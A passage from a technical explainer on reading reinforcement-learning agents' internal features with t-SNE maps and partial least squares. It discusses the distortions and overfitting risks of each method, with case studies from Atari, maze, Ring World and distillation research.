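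Distances between groups are also unreliable. With σᵢ at 1, a state at distance 10 has a numerator of about 10⁻²², and one at distance 50 has an even smaller numerator. Both are so close to zero that the difference has almost no effect on which state t-SNE places further away. Wattenberg and colleagues also tried three clusters of 50 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another. The clusters looked equally spaced at low perplexities, but a perplexity of 50 showed the distances well. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities they tried showed the distances well.

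The map also can't show how strongly the groups differ. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) bases its proof on a property of the first formula. Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), which cancels. The probabilities therefore stay the same, and so does the set of maps the algorithm can settle on.

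The silhouette score is a common measure of how distinct groups are. For each state, a is the average distance to the other states in its group, and b is the average distance to the states in the nearest other group. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, averaged over all states. In the table's two groups, each state starts at distance 1 from every other state in its own group and distance 10 from every state in the other group.

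| Added to every squared distance | Distance within a group | Distance between groups | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 10.05 | 14.14 | 0.29 |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 100.5 | 0.005 |

All three sets of features can produce exactly the same map. High-dimensional noise has roughly this effect because it adds a similar amount to every squared distance. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that this can help a researcher who wants to see structure despite the noise. But a map can show two tight islands even when the difference between them in the features is tiny compared with the noise. Many researchers first reduce the features with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. This breaks the exact equivalence, but even with PCA, Bergam and colleagues found datasets with similar maps and very different silhouette scores.

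A t-SNE map can also hide rare states. Bergam and colleagues prove that when there are many points, no converged t-SNE map can separate a single point from the others by much more than three times the others' width, however extreme that point is in the original data. In their sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds with the other records, while PCA kept most of the frauds separate. A map of an agent's features could likewise mix the few states just before a crash with the rest.

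Labels that are linearly separable may also not separate on a t-SNE map. Suppose a layer has 512 features, each varying randomly with standard deviation 1, and two labels differ only in the average of one feature, which is −2 for one label and +2 for the other. A linear probe can classify about 98% of states correctly. But the average squared distance is 1,024 between states with the same label and 1,040 between states with different labels, and individual pairs typically differ from these averages by about 64. Because t-SNE places states using the distances between them, its map would mostly mix the two labels.

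A t-SNE map can also make two groups easy to tell apart when no flat boundary divides them in the original space. Wattenberg and colleagues mapped two groups with the same centre, one 50 times more tightly packed than the other. At a perplexity of 50, the map showed the loose group as a ring around the tight one. No flat boundary can divide the original groups because the tight one lies at the centre of the loose one.

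### The maps of Atari agents

DQN (deep Q-network) is an agent that learns action values for Atari games from screen images. *Human-Level Control Through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu et al., 2015) includes a t-SNE map of its last hidden layer during Space Invaders, with each state coloured by the value the agent assigned to it. Frames that looked alike tended to lie close together, as did some frames that looked different but had similar expected rewards.

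Smooth colours on such a map are limited evidence about the features. The action values are a linear function of the last-layer features, so two states with nearly identical features must have nearly identical value estimates. It is more informative that some different-looking frames were close together, because a network could give two states the same value while keeping their features far apart.

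Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, turned these maps into a method for studying what DQN agents do. They recorded 120,000 game states with 512 last-layer features each, reduced the features to 50 dimensions with PCA and applied t-SNE. They then coloured the map by value estimate, by time and by facts extracted from the game, such as the ball's position or the number of bricks left. Clicking on a point showed its frame and a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect the network's value estimate.

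In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side so that the ball bounces around above the wall. Zahavy and colleagues found three clusters in which the agent was digging a tunnel on the left, and it stayed in them until the tunnel was finished. Every path from these clusters to the next ones went through a single spot on the map. They interpreted the finished tunnel as a sub-goal, and the digging as a skill with a clear beginning and end. In another cluster, a bug in the emulator had let the ball through an unfinished tunnel. The agent gave these states the same high value as those with a finished tunnel, which Zahavy and colleagues took as a sign that its features reflected how the game works as well as how it looks.

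Their results for Seaquest show that features can separate states without the agent understanding the difference. The player steers a submarine that must shoot enemies, rescue divers and surface for air. The map separated states by oxygen level and by whether the agent had collected a diver, but the agent had not learned what divers were for. The saliency maps suggested that it sometimes mistook divers for enemies, and it shot at one. Having a diver available or on board did not raise its value estimates, and it never collected more than two, although the large bonus requires six.

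Zahavy and colleagues also clustered the states automatically by their map coordinates and value estimates. They adapted the clustering so that consecutive states would tend to fall in the same cluster, then built a simplified model of the agent's behaviour from the clusters. The model they selected beat all 10,000 models with random clusters. Random clusters are easy to beat, though, because one of the criteria favours clusters that the agent seldom leaves. Any method that groups states close together in time would do well on that criterion, even if the network had learned nothing.

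### Why an agent's states form strands

Consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical, so their features usually are too. At a perplexity of 30, t-SNE uses about 30 neighbours for each state, and these can be the 15 frames before it and the 15 after it. t-SNE then tends to draw each stretch of play as a strand. A network with random weights can also produce strands, because a small change in the pixels usually causes a small change in its activations.

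Anything that changes slowly will look well organised along these strands. Oxygen in Seaquest and the number of bricks left in Breakout both change slowly and are visible on the screen, so a map of the raw pixels might also separate states by them. The game's rules also produce some of the orderly movement between clusters. Bricks in Breakout don't grow back, so any agent that keeps hitting the left side will pass through the stages of a tunnel in the same order. That order is weaker evidence about the agent than its choice of the left side.

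Zahavy and colleagues noted that clustering methods usually assume independent samples, which an agent's states are not. They adapted their clustering so that the groups followed time more closely. This suited their search for skills, but it can't show whether the groups reflect what the agent learned or only the similarity of successive frames. To test this, a researcher can keep only one state from every few hundred frames, or draw a few states from each of many separate episodes. If the groups still form and contain states from different episodes, nearness in time can't explain them.

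### Maze maps that did not track performance

Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, compared t-SNE maps from different methods with how well the resulting agents performed. A zero-shot agent first trains on recorded moves without rewards, then receives a reward function and must act well immediately, with no further learning. In their maze tests, the task was to reach each of 20 goals.

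They made t-SNE maps of the features from each method. The table sorts ten of the methods by whether the map showed the maze's layout and by the agents' average score after training on one of the datasets.

| | Scores from 532 to 759 | Scores from 4 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Map shows the maze | Contrastive learning; low-rank transition model; forward-backward representation | Autoencoder; next-state prediction |
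| Map is less clear | Laplacian eigenfunctions; low-rank successor model | Random network; action prediction; prediction of the next state's features |

Three of the five methods with a clear map performed well, and so did two of the five without one. Touati and colleagues concluded that a map's resemblance to the maze did not appear to correlate with performance. With only ten methods and one kind of maze, these results can't rule out a weak relationship, but they show that a recognisable map is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance.

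The autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct its input, shows why. Its input was the agent's position (x, y), so it could succeed by keeping those two numbers, and a map of them looks like the maze. But most of these methods, including the autoencoder, have to approximate the reward as a weighted sum of the features. A reward for reaching one spot in the middle of the maze is high there and zero all around it. No weighted sum of x and y has that shape, so the features contained the agent's full position in a form that this type of agent couldn't use.

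Here, a simple measure distinguished the high-scoring methods from the others better than the maps did. Touati and colleagues measured the share of feature dimensions along which the features varied by more than a small threshold. It was 1.0 for all five high-scoring methods and between 0.15 and 0.38 for the others. Like the maps, though, this share is not a general guide to performance. In another environment, with a simulated four-legged robot, next-state prediction again had a share of only 0.15 but got some of the best scores.

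### Maps over the course of training

In *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning*, Schlegel, Tkachuk and colleagues (2023) used t-SNE on a task where they knew in advance which groups to expect. The environment, Ring World, is a ring of ten positions. The agent observes only a single bit, which is on at one position and off at the rest. It moves clockwise or anticlockwise at random and learns to predict when it would next see the bit on if it kept going in one direction. To do this, it has to remember how far it has moved since it last saw the bit on.

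Schlegel and colleagues compared two small recurrent networks. The additive network takes the last action as an extra input, while the multiplicative network uses a different set of weights for each action. With about the same number of weights, the multiplicative network made more accurate predictions. To find out why, they recorded the memory of trained networks for 1,000 steps and mapped it using t-SNE with a perplexity of 30. An ideal memory would form ten clusters, one per position. Once the position is known, the last action makes no difference to the future, so the task doesn't require separate clusters for different last actions at the same position.

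The map from the additive network's best run separated the positions, but it also split them strongly by the last action. The multiplicative network's map from a run with the same random seed mostly had one cluster per position. When Schlegel and colleagues mapped a typical run of each network, only the multiplicative network's map separated the positions.

Schlegel and colleagues also made maps at several points in training to check whether the split by action was just a stage of learning. After 100,000 steps the multiplicative network also split positions by action, but by 300,000 steps those groups had mostly merged. The additive network's groups were still separate after 500,000 steps. The maps suggested that the multiplicative network learned to merge histories that lead to the same position, whereas Schlegel and colleagues had originally suspected that it was better at separating histories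 by action.

Strands are less of a problem in this experiment than in Atari, because the agent jumps between a few distinct positions and returns to each many times. But each map shows only one run, whereas the prediction errors are averages over 50 runs. The maps support the new explanation but don't measure how much of the difference in accuracy it accounts for.

### Critics and defenders

In *The Specious Art of Single-Cell Genomics* (2023), Tara Chari and Lior Pachter attacked the use of t-SNE maps in genomics, where they are very common. According to Bergam and colleagues, Chari and Pachter found that maps made with t-SNE and a similar method, UMAP, were highly distorted and often misrepresented both neighbourhoods and clusters. If so, t-SNE isn't guaranteed to preserve even the neighbourhoods it is designed to preserve.

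Some of this distortion is unavoidable. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations*, a 2025 paper, proves that for many datasets no method can keep neighbours close and other points far apart in a small, fixed number of dimensions. In a plane, for example, a point can be the single nearest neighbour of at most five others, but in hundreds of dimensions it can be the nearest neighbour of thousands. Bergam and colleagues took 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions and added one point at the centre. It became the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map.

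Other results are more favourable to t-SNE. Bergam and colleagues cite earlier proofs that it shows clusters when the original data contain round, well-separated ones. The proofs don't establish the converse, so clusters on a map may not exist in the features. *Quantifying Local and Global Fidelity of Nonlinear Embeddings* (2026) tests the common belief that t-SNE preserves local structure and PCA preserves global structure. Results on some datasets supported that contrast, but t-SNE did better than PCA at both scales on a set of grocery orders. The reliability of the large-scale layout therefore depends on the data, and a researcher can test it.

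Defenders of t-SNE generally recommend it for exploration. Wattenberg and colleagues argue that it often finds structure that other methods miss, and that users can learn to read it by studying simple cases. The Atari maps partly support this view, because they led to two specific claims that could be checked without the maps. Zahavy and colleagues inferred from the clusters in Pacman that the agent collected the four bonus items in a fixed order, and confirmed this by plotting when it collected each one. Their maps also placed the first frames of each game in odd, isolated spots with wrong value estimates. DQN fills in the missing earlier frames with zeros at the start of a game, and Zahavy and colleagues suggested repeating the first frame instead.

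### How to check a map

A researcher should first check that the groups don't depend on the settings. Wattenberg and colleagues mapped 500 points of pure noise, and at a perplexity of 2 the map showed what looked like clear clusters. When they mapped a knotted loop five times at that perplexity, two runs gave a circle and three broke the loop in different places. At a perplexity of 50, all five runs looked the same. Repeating the map with different random seeds and perplexities, or with part of the data left out, exposes problems like these. *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) found that t-SNE generally preserved neighbourhoods better than UMAP, but that both were sensitive to such changes in the data.

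If researchers make many t-SNE maps and publish the one where the colours separate best, they favour maps that happen to agree with their labels. *MEDAL* (2026) offers a diagnostic that shows where a map is distorted and helps researchers choose between maps without relying on how the colours look.

As with probes, the researcher should also map an untrained network's features, using the same frames and settings. Groups that appear on both maps aren't evidence of learning. Touati and colleagues' random network produced a roughly circular shape instead of a maze. The maze shape in the autoencoder's features therefore came from training, even though the agent couldn't use those features to reach its goals.

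Finally, the researcher should check any grouping on the map against the original feature space. One quick way is to pick a state, find its nearest neighbours in that space and highlight them on the map. *FADEx* (2026) did this for two points. One point's neighbours stayed together, while the other point, which the paper's distortion score had flagged, had neighbours scattered widely across the map.

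A score computed on the whole dataset is better still, but it should match the claim. A linear probe tests whether a flat boundary divides the states, and the silhouette score tests whether they form compact, well-separated groups. To test whether similar states are neighbours, the researcher can exclude neighbours from the same stretch of play and count how many of each state's remaining nearest neighbours share its label. In Ring World, about 10% of randomly chosen neighbours would share a state's position, so if close to 100% of the nearest neighbours did, that would confirm that the memory groups states by position, whatever the map looks like.

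## What does partial least squares add, and how can it mislead?

The axes of a t-SNE map have no meaning, so a researcher can't tell from the map which combination of units produces a gap between two groups. Partial least squares (PLS) produces a map whose axes are weighted sums of the features, with the weights chosen so that positions along the axes vary with the labels. Herman Wold published the usual algorithm in 1975. Chemists have long used PLS on data with many measurements and few samples, and Guillet and colleagues applied it to game-playing agents.

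If a straight line divides two groups on a PLS plot, a flat boundary also divides them in the original feature space, because each of the plot's axes is a linear function of the features. A t-SNE map doesn't support that conclusion. But when samples are scarce, PLS can cleanly separate even groups defined by random labels.

### The algorithm

Suppose a researcher records n states from the ball-and-paddle game, with p features for each. The features form a table X with n rows and p columns. The agent's actions form a table Y with one column each for left, stay and right. Each row of Y has a 1 in the column of the action the agent took and 0 in the others. PLS then works as follows:

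1. Subtract the average of each column of X and Y from that column.
2. Find the unit vector w, with one weight per feature, and the unit vector c, with one weight per action, that maximise cov(Xw, Yc).
3. Compute the scores t = Xw. Each state gets one score, which is its position on the first axis.
4. Remove from X everything that t explains, by replacing X with X − t(tᵀX)/(tᵀt).
5. Return to step 2 with what is left of X, and continue until there are enough axes.

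Because of step 4, the scores on each new axis are uncorrelated with the scores on all earlier axes. To get predictions as well as a plot, a researcher then fits an ordinary linear regression of Y on the scores. When Y contains class labels, such as actions, the method is called PLS discriminant analysis (PLS-DA).

If there is only one label column, y, step 2 has a simple solution. The covariance to maximise is w · Xᵀy / (n − 1), and the dot product of a unit vector with a fixed vector is largest when the two point the same way. The first weight vector is therefore proportional to Xᵀy. For an agent with two actions, coded 1 and 0, this works out as

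Xᵀy = (n₁n₀/n)(z̄₁ − z̄₀),

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of states with each action and z̄₁ and z̄₀ are their average feature vectors. The first PLS axis simply runs from one average to the other.

PLS therefore can't find a distinction between groups with equal averages. In the earlier "same half of the screen" example, the two groups have the same average, so Xᵀy is zero and no direction covaries with the label.

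With several label columns, w is the leading eigenvector of XᵀYYᵀX, as *PLS-based approach for fair representation learning* (2025) explains. Neuroimaging researchers often skip steps 4 and 5 and take all the weight vectors at once from a singular value decomposition of XᵀY. This method can't produce more axes than there are independent label columns. The three action columns add up to 1 in every row, so only two are independent, and this method gives at most two axes.

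### An example with two features

Suppose the agent moves right in half the states (y = 1) and left in the other half (y = −1). One feature depends on the background's brightness and is +10 or −10 regardless of the action. The other feature is 0.2 or 1.4 when the agent moves right and −0.2 or −1.4 when it moves left. All combinations are equally common.

| | Background feature | Action feature |
|---|---|---|
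| Variance | 100 | 1 |
| Covariance with the action | 0 | 0.8 |
| Weight on the first PCA axis | 1 | 0 |
| Weight on the first PLS axis | 0 | 1 |

The first PCA axis captures 99% of the variance in these features but carries no information about the action, whereas the first PLS axis captures 1% and separates the two actions perfectly.

The background's covariance with the action is exactly zero only because the example contains every combination equally often. In a random sample of n independent states, it would typically differ from zero by about 10/√n. With 100 states that is 1.0, more than the action feature's covariance of 0.8. The PLS weights would then be about 0.78 for the background and 0.62 for the action feature. Because the background feature also varies ten times as much, the scores would mostly show the background.

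Even using 10,000 states doesn't fully solve the problem. A chance covariance of 0.1 gives weights of (0.12, 0.99). Changing the background then moves a state's score by 2.5, while changing the action moves it by only 1.6 on average.

Researchers can avoid this by standardising the features, which means dividing each column by its standard deviation. With 100 states, the background's chance covariance falls to about 0.1, while the action feature's stays at 0.8. A change of background now moves the score by about 0.25. Standardising also stops PCA from ranking the background above the action, but it doesn't put the action first. The two standardised features have equal variance and no correlation, so every direction captures the same variance.

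Standardising has drawbacks in a neural network. It gives a unit that is almost always inactive the same variance as the most active unit, so the inactive unit's rare activations count for as much. It also scales each unit separately. If 300 units all follow the background, each has a variance of 1 after standardising, but the direction they share has a variance of 300.

The scale of the labels also affects PLS. An action that the agent takes in 1% of states has an indicator column with a standard deviation of about 0.1, compared with 0.5 for an action it takes half the time. Without standardised labels, the rare action will have little influence on the PLS components, even though it might be the one that avoids a crash.

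### Related methods

The quantity that PLS maximises is a product of three terms:

cov(Xw, Yc) = sd(Xw) × corr(Xw, Yc) × sd(Yc).

PCA maximises only the variance of the projected features and ignores the labels. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) maximises only the correlation between the projected features and the labels. According to *Latent Variable Models in the Era of Industrial Big Data* (2022), CCA may therefore discard important information in the data, whereas PLS is also designed to keep as much variation as possible.

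Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) finds the direction along which groups differ most relative to the variation within them. With action indicators as labels, it finds the same directions as CCA. For two groups, its weight vector is proportional to S⁻¹(z̄₁ − z̄₀), where z̄₀ and z̄₁ are the groups' average feature vectors and S is the within-group covariance matrix. PLS uses z̄₁ − z̄₀ without S⁻¹, so its first axis doesn't correct for noise that several features share.

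For example, let the action y be 1 (right) or −1 (left), and let a background signal b be 3 or −3. Unit A's activation is y + b, and unit B's is b plus a little independent noise. LDA subtracts B from A and recovers the action almost exactly. The first PLS axis uses only A, because B doesn't covary with the action. Its scores are 4 and −2 when the agent moves right, and 2 and −4 when it moves left, so no cut-off separates the actions. The second axis does separate them. A mixture on one axis therefore doesn't show that the features fail to separate the labels.

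LDA's correction requires S to have an inverse. S has none if two units are perfectly correlated or if there are fewer states than features. CCA has a similar problem when features outnumber samples, because it can then usually find a correlation of 1 with any labels. PLS still runs in these conditions, which is the main reason to prefer it when there are many correlated features and few samples. *A Quick and Efficient Non-Targeted Screening Test for Saffron Authentication* uses PLS-DA rather than LDA for this reason. Its data table had 235 rows and 2,001 columns, and many of the columns were strongly correlated.

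Regularised LDA is a compromise that adds a constant to the diagonal of S so that S can be inverted. As the constant grows, S matters less and the weight vector turns towards z̄₁ − z̄₀, the first PLS direction. A ridge-regression probe with a very strong penalty gives nearly the same direction. PLS therefore adds little to a well-tuned linear probe as a test of linear separability. It is more useful for showing how several groups lie relative to one another on a few common axes.

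Whether PLS picks out the relevant features depends on the data. *So you think you can PLS-DA?* (Ruiz-Perez, Guan and colleagues, 2020) tests which methods find a few informative features among many noisy ones. PLS-DA did much better than PCA when the informative features formed two clusters, even with few samples and clusters that were close together. But when the label depended on whether the sum of the informative features passed a threshold, PCA did better, and PLS-DA classified samples no better than chance.

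The threshold result is surprising. If the informative features varied independently and the threshold split the samples evenly, each feature would covary with the label, and PLS would find them given enough samples. Ruiz-Perez and colleagues note that PCA succeeded only because the informative features were the only correlated ones. So the result probably reflects how they generated the data and doesn't show that PLS fails on linear rules in general.

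### Clean clusters from random labels

In another experiment, Ruiz-Perez and colleagues applied PLS-DA to random points with random labels. As they went from twice as many samples as features to 200 times as many features as samples, the two groups looked increasingly separate on the plots, although the labels were unrelated to the features.

This happens because the first weight vector is proportional to Xᵀy, the sum of all the samples, each multiplied by its own label. A sample's score is its projection onto this vector, and because the sum includes the sample itself, the score is pushed towards the sample's label. For n samples with p independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and labels of 1 or −1, the push is about √(p/n). The other samples add random variation with a standard deviation of about 1, so the two groups' averages are about 2√(p/n) standard deviations apart.

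A new sample is not in the sum, so it gets no push. The table compares the separation this formula predicts with the cross-validation error rates that Ruiz-Perez and colleagues measured. They repeatedly fitted PLS-DA to part of the data and tested it on the rest.

| Samples : features | Predicted gap between groups, in standard deviations | Predicted share of fitted samples on the correct side | Measured error on samples left out |
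|---|---|---|---|
| 2 : 1 | 1.4 | 76% | 0.53 |
| 1 : 2 | 2.8 | 92% | 0.53 |
| 1 : 20 | 8.9 | over 99.99% | 0.50 |
| 1 : 200 | 28 | over 99.99% | 0.48 |

The predictions cover only the first axis, and adding more axes widens the gap. Cover's counting result implies that once features outnumber samples, some hyperplane can separate almost any labelling, and PLS moves towards such a hyperplane from its first step.

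If the labels were random and the agent's layer had 512 units, 100 independent states would give a gap of 4.5 standard deviations. With 10,000 independent states, the gap would shrink to 0.45, and the plot would show two heavily overlapping clouds. But if the 10,000 frames came from only 100 distinct situations, each with a single random label, the gap would be 4.5 again.

PLS is less likely to overfit when features are correlated, because 512 units that vary along only about 20 directions behave more like 20 features. Krämer and Sugiyama (2010) studied this effect in *The Degrees of Freedom of Partial Least Squares Regression* using degrees of freedom, which measure how closely a model's fitted values follow changes in the labels. A regression on m principal components has m + 1 degrees of freedom, counting the constant. PLS with m axes had more than that in all three datasets they tested,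 because changing a label also changes the axes, and the excess was greater when the features were less correlated.

If standardised features are completely uncorrelated, a single PLS axis gives the same predictions as a regression on every feature. In one of their datasets, on ozone levels, an ordinary regression on all 12 variables would use 13 degrees of freedom. PLS used at least 4 with one axis and more than 10 with three.

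The number of PLS axes is a poor guide to how simply the features encode something. On the ozone data, PLS needed fewer axes than PCA to predict well, but its models used more degrees of freedom, and the two methods had similar errors on new data. If two PLS axes separate an agent's actions where PCA needs ten, that may be because PLS used the labels to choose its axes.

### Held-out projection

The simplest remedy is to fit the axes on training episodes and plot separate test episodes. The researcher computes the averages, standard deviations and weights from the training episodes alone, then applies them unchanged to the test episodes. If the groups separate only in the training episodes, the separation came from the fitting.

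Each weight vector after the first applies to the features after step 4 has removed what the earlier axes explain, so multiplying it by a new state's original features gives the wrong score. As *Relation between PLS and OLS regression in terms of the eigenvalue distribution* (2023) describes, one can convert the weights into vectors that apply directly to the original features. Researchers should also use these converted weights to judge how much each unit contributes to an axis.

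Cross-validation uses every episode as test data, but it fits new axes in each round. The axes' directions differ between rounds and their signs can flip, so held-out scores from different rounds aren't comparable on one plot. Pooling the predicted labels and reporting their accuracy is better.

Held-out states from familiar situations may still be an easy test. *Using deep neural networks to evaluate object vision tasks in rats* (Vinken and Op de Beeck, 2021) re-examined an experiment in which rats learned to tell two objects apart and then recognised them at new sizes and angles. Vinken and Op de Beeck fitted linear classifiers to 14 views of the objects and tested them on 40 new ones. A classifier given only pixels was right on 89% of the new views. This result ruled out the possibility that the classifier had separated the original views only by chance, but it didn't show that the task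 required abstract features.

### Choosing the number of axes

The researcher must also choose how many axes to keep, and this choice can bias the score. Suppose the labels are random and the researcher tries ten different numbers of axes on the same 100 test states. Each accuracy will be close to 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the ten results were independent, the best would average about 0.58, so reporting only that score would make the random labels look predictable.

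In *A Data-Driven Analysis of the Perceptual and Neural Responses to Natural Objects*, Watson and Andrews (2024) avoided this by separating the choice from the final test. They used PLS to predict brain responses to 720 kinds of object from 66 properties, which earlier researchers had derived from people's similarity judgements. The responses came from brain scans of three people and covered about 20,000 points on the cortex.

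Watson and Andrews set aside 240 objects for the final test and split the other 480 into five parts. They fitted models with between one and ten axes on four parts and tested them on the fifth, repeating this until each part had been used once for testing. Accuracy levelled off between four and six axes, so they kept five. After making that choice, they fitted the model to all 480 objects and tested it on the 240 for the first time.

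To estimate how accurate predictions could be by chance, they shuffled the training objects' properties relative to the brain responses 1,000 times and refitted PLS each time. With 20,000 points on the cortex, some will look predictable by luck, so they recorded the highest accuracy anywhere on the cortex in each shuffle. They counted a result from the unshuffled data as significant only if it beat 95% of those maxima.

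### The limits of shuffled labels

A shuffle test is valid only if the researcher repeats the whole procedure for each shuffle. For an agent, the researcher should also move whole series of labels between episodes, as with linear probes. Even then, a significant result can be uninformative, as Danyluik, Zeighami and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating permutation-based inference for partial least squares analysis of neuroimaging data*.

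Danyluik and colleagues examined a standard permutation test in neuroimaging, which uses the version of PLS based on a singular value decomposition. After each shuffle of the data, the researcher rotates the new axes to match the original ones as closely as possible, which is meant to make them comparable. Danyluik and colleagues applied this test to random numbers, with 90 columns on one side and 10 on the other. With rotation, the first axis nearly always came out significant, except in small samples when they rotated only the smaller side.

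The rotation causes the error. The first axis from a shuffled dataset already captures as much covariance as any axis can, so rotating it can only shift some of that covariance to later axes. This lowers the threshold that the real first axis has to exceed. The error occurs only with several label columns, because with one column this version of PLS has only one axis and rotation cannot shift covariance to another.

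Tests without the rotation rarely made this mistake on random data, but in large samples they can label unstable axes as significant. Danyluik and colleagues related the thickness of 64 brain regions to 17 lifestyle factors in 28,804 people. All 17 possible axes were significant, although the first explained most of the covariance and those after the fourth were unstable. A researcher with hundreds of thousands of frames from an agent can expect the same, because almost any slight association will be significant in a sample that large.

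Danyluik and colleagues recommend reporting the share of covariance that each axis explains and the axis's stability alongside its significance. To measure stability, the researcher splits the data in half at random, fits PLS to each half and correlates the two weight vectors. Both measures stayed low on random data and rose when the simulated effect was stronger or the sample larger. With an agent, the halves should consist of different episodes.

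### A display kept separate from the measurement

Neuroscientists who record from hundreds of cells face much the same task as researchers who study an agent's hidden layer. In *Noise correlations in neural ensemble activity limit the accuracy of hippocampal spatial representations*, Hazon, Minces and colleagues (2022) recorded 151 to 497 neurons at a time in mice running back and forth along a 120-centimetre track. They wanted to know how precisely the neurons encoded the animal's position, and whether noise shared between neurons limited that precision.

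To show the effect of shared noise, they used PLS to find the directions in neural activity that best followed the animal's position and running direction. They plotted activity along the first two directions, with one point for each stretch of track on each run. A second plot used the same axes for data in which they had shuffled each neuron's activity between runs at the same place. This kept each neuron's average response but removed the noise that neurons shared. In the shuffled plot, the clouds of points for neighbouring places were tighter and looked easier to tell apart.

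Hazon and colleagues fitted these axes to the entire session, without holding out any runs, so that they could show the whole session on one set of axes. They state that they didn't rely on PLS for an unbiased estimate of accuracy. They later cross-validated PLS in several two- and three-dimensional views to confirm that the picture was accurate. The risk of a chance pattern was also fairly low, because each session had at least 60 runs through 20 stretches of track, which gives at least 1,200 points for fewer than 500 neurons.

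They measured precision separately, using linear classifiers fitted on half of the runs and tested on the other half. The typical error in the decoded position was 9.4 centimetres for the real data and 5.2 centimetres for the shuffled data. These figures support the claim that shared noise limits precision, and they don't depend on the PLS plot.

Hazon and colleagues also split the shared noise into its main directions and calculated how much information about position lay along each. The six directions with the most noise contained only a small part of the total information, and recovering most of it took many more dimensions. Two places that overlap on a two-dimensional PLS plot may therefore be easy to tell apart using all the neurons.

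## What did the study that combined t-SNE, PLS and a linear classifier find?

In a study presented in 2022 at the first Conference on Lifelong Learning Agents, Guillet and colleagues drew t-SNE and PLS plots of the same agents' features, then measured the separation with a linear classifier. They studied distillation, in which one network, the student, learns to imitate the outputs of trained networks, the experts. They expected a student that imitates many experts to ignore whatever only one expert relied on, so that its features would separate states by the best action and carry over to new levels. The students' features separated actions better than the experts' in nearly every comparison, but some of these students failed completely on new levels.

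### A pendulum with 30 variables

The first experiment used a task in which the researchers knew which inputs mattered. The agent has to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there by applying a torque of −2, 0 or 2 at each step. In the standard version, the agent observes three variables. Guillet and colleagues added 27 more and created several levels that differ only in these extra variables.

| Variables | Content | Same rule on every level? |
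|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Cosine and sine of the angle, angular velocity | Yes |
| 4–13 | Random weighted sums of the first three | No, each level has its own weights |
| 14–23 | Random weighted sums of the first three, plus a little noise | Yes |
| 24–26 | Copies of three earlier variables | No, each level copies different ones |
| 27–30 | Pure noise | Yes, but they carry no information |

They trained one expert per level, each with two hidden layers of 32 units. The student then played an episode on one level while that level's expert computed outputs for the states the student visited. The student's weights were adjusted to bring its outputs closer to the expert's, and the student moved on to the next level.

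An expert can rely on variables 4 to 13 because they are as informative as the originals on its own level. But variable 4 might be 0.8 times the velocity on one level and −0.5 times the velocity on another. A network that reads the velocity from variable 4 would then get the velocity's direction right on the first level and wrong on the second. The student uses one set of weights for all levels, so it does best by relying on variables that have the same meaning on every level.

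Guillet and colleagues set three criteria for a good representation. The policy should depend on the important variables and no others, the features should cluster states that share an optimal action, and the policy should keep some of its performance on new tasks.

They tested the first criterion by measuring how strongly small changes in each input affected the network's output. The experts relied on both the original and the redundant variables. A student of 12 experts relied only on the three original variables, and a student of four experts came close to doing the same. The student ignored even variables 14 to 23, which would have been useful on every level. This is probably because the original variables carry the same information without noise.

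### From the plots to a measurement

For the second criterion, the study mapped the 32 features of the last hidden layer with t-SNE. Because t-SNE does not use the network's output, the study also plotted the features with PLS, which uses the actions to choose the axes. In both plots, states with the same action looked closer together in the student than in the expert.

To avoid relying on that impression, Guillet and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), which finds the flat boundary with the widest margin between groups. They trained it once on the first three PLS directions and once on all 32, which amounts to skipping PLS. According to their appendix, the SVM learned to imitate the expert's policy, so the labels were the actions the expert would take. They call these actions optimal, although some of the experts were poorly trained.

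| Network | Accuracy, 3 PLS directions | Accuracy, all 32 directions |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 78.05% | 91.29% |
| Student of 2 experts | 75.56% | 91.60% |
| Student of 3 experts | 80.65% | 93.60% |
| Student of 4 experts | 81.33% | 93.43% |
| Student of 6 experts | 83.06% | 93.68% |
| Student of 12 experts | 88.03% | 95.37% |
| Student of 24 experts | 91.01% | 95.81% |

These are averages over 20 repetitions, with standard deviations between about 1 and 6 points. With 24 experts, the student's advantage was 13 points in three directions but only 4.5 points in the full feature space. The experts' features thus already separated most states by action, and distilling 24 experts mainly increased how much of that separation a few directions could capture.

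The variables the student uses can't fully explain this change. On any one level, variables 4 to 13 are exact weighted sums of the first three, so a unit that uses them responds to the same underlying state as a unit that uses the originals. A student that ignores the extra variables can't distinguish the levels, so it has to learn a compromise between its experts. This averaging may also have contributed to the change, because the experts' individual errors may partly cancel. Imitation alone doesn't produce the change, since the student of two experts was no better than the experts in three directions.

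### Eight video games

Guillet and colleagues then repeated the test on five Atari games and three Procgen games. One student imitated the experts for all five Atari games. For each Procgen game, a student imitated 50 experts, each trained on a single level. These students learned through Actor-Mimic, a method that also encourages the student's features in an earlier layer to contain the same information as the experts' features. Guillet and colleagues stopped training early, and the Atari experts trained for only about a sixteenth of the usual number of steps.

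They also measured how many pixels mattered to each network. They blurred small regions of the screen, recorded how much the output changed, rescaled these changes to run from 0 to 1, and counted the pixels that scored above 0.05.

| Game | Expert accuracy (SD) | Student accuracy (SD) | Gain in points | Important pixels, expert → student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 77.00% (1.25) | 79.03% (3.50) | 2.03 | 239 → 70 |
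| Pong | 75.29% (1.90) | 80.99% (1.78) | 5.70 | 148 → 68 |
| VideoPinball | 71.23% (3.58) | 80.83% (8.43) | 9.60 | 331 → 173 |
| Carnival | 70.07% (1.13) | 72.36% (2.15) | 2.29 | 616 → 84 |
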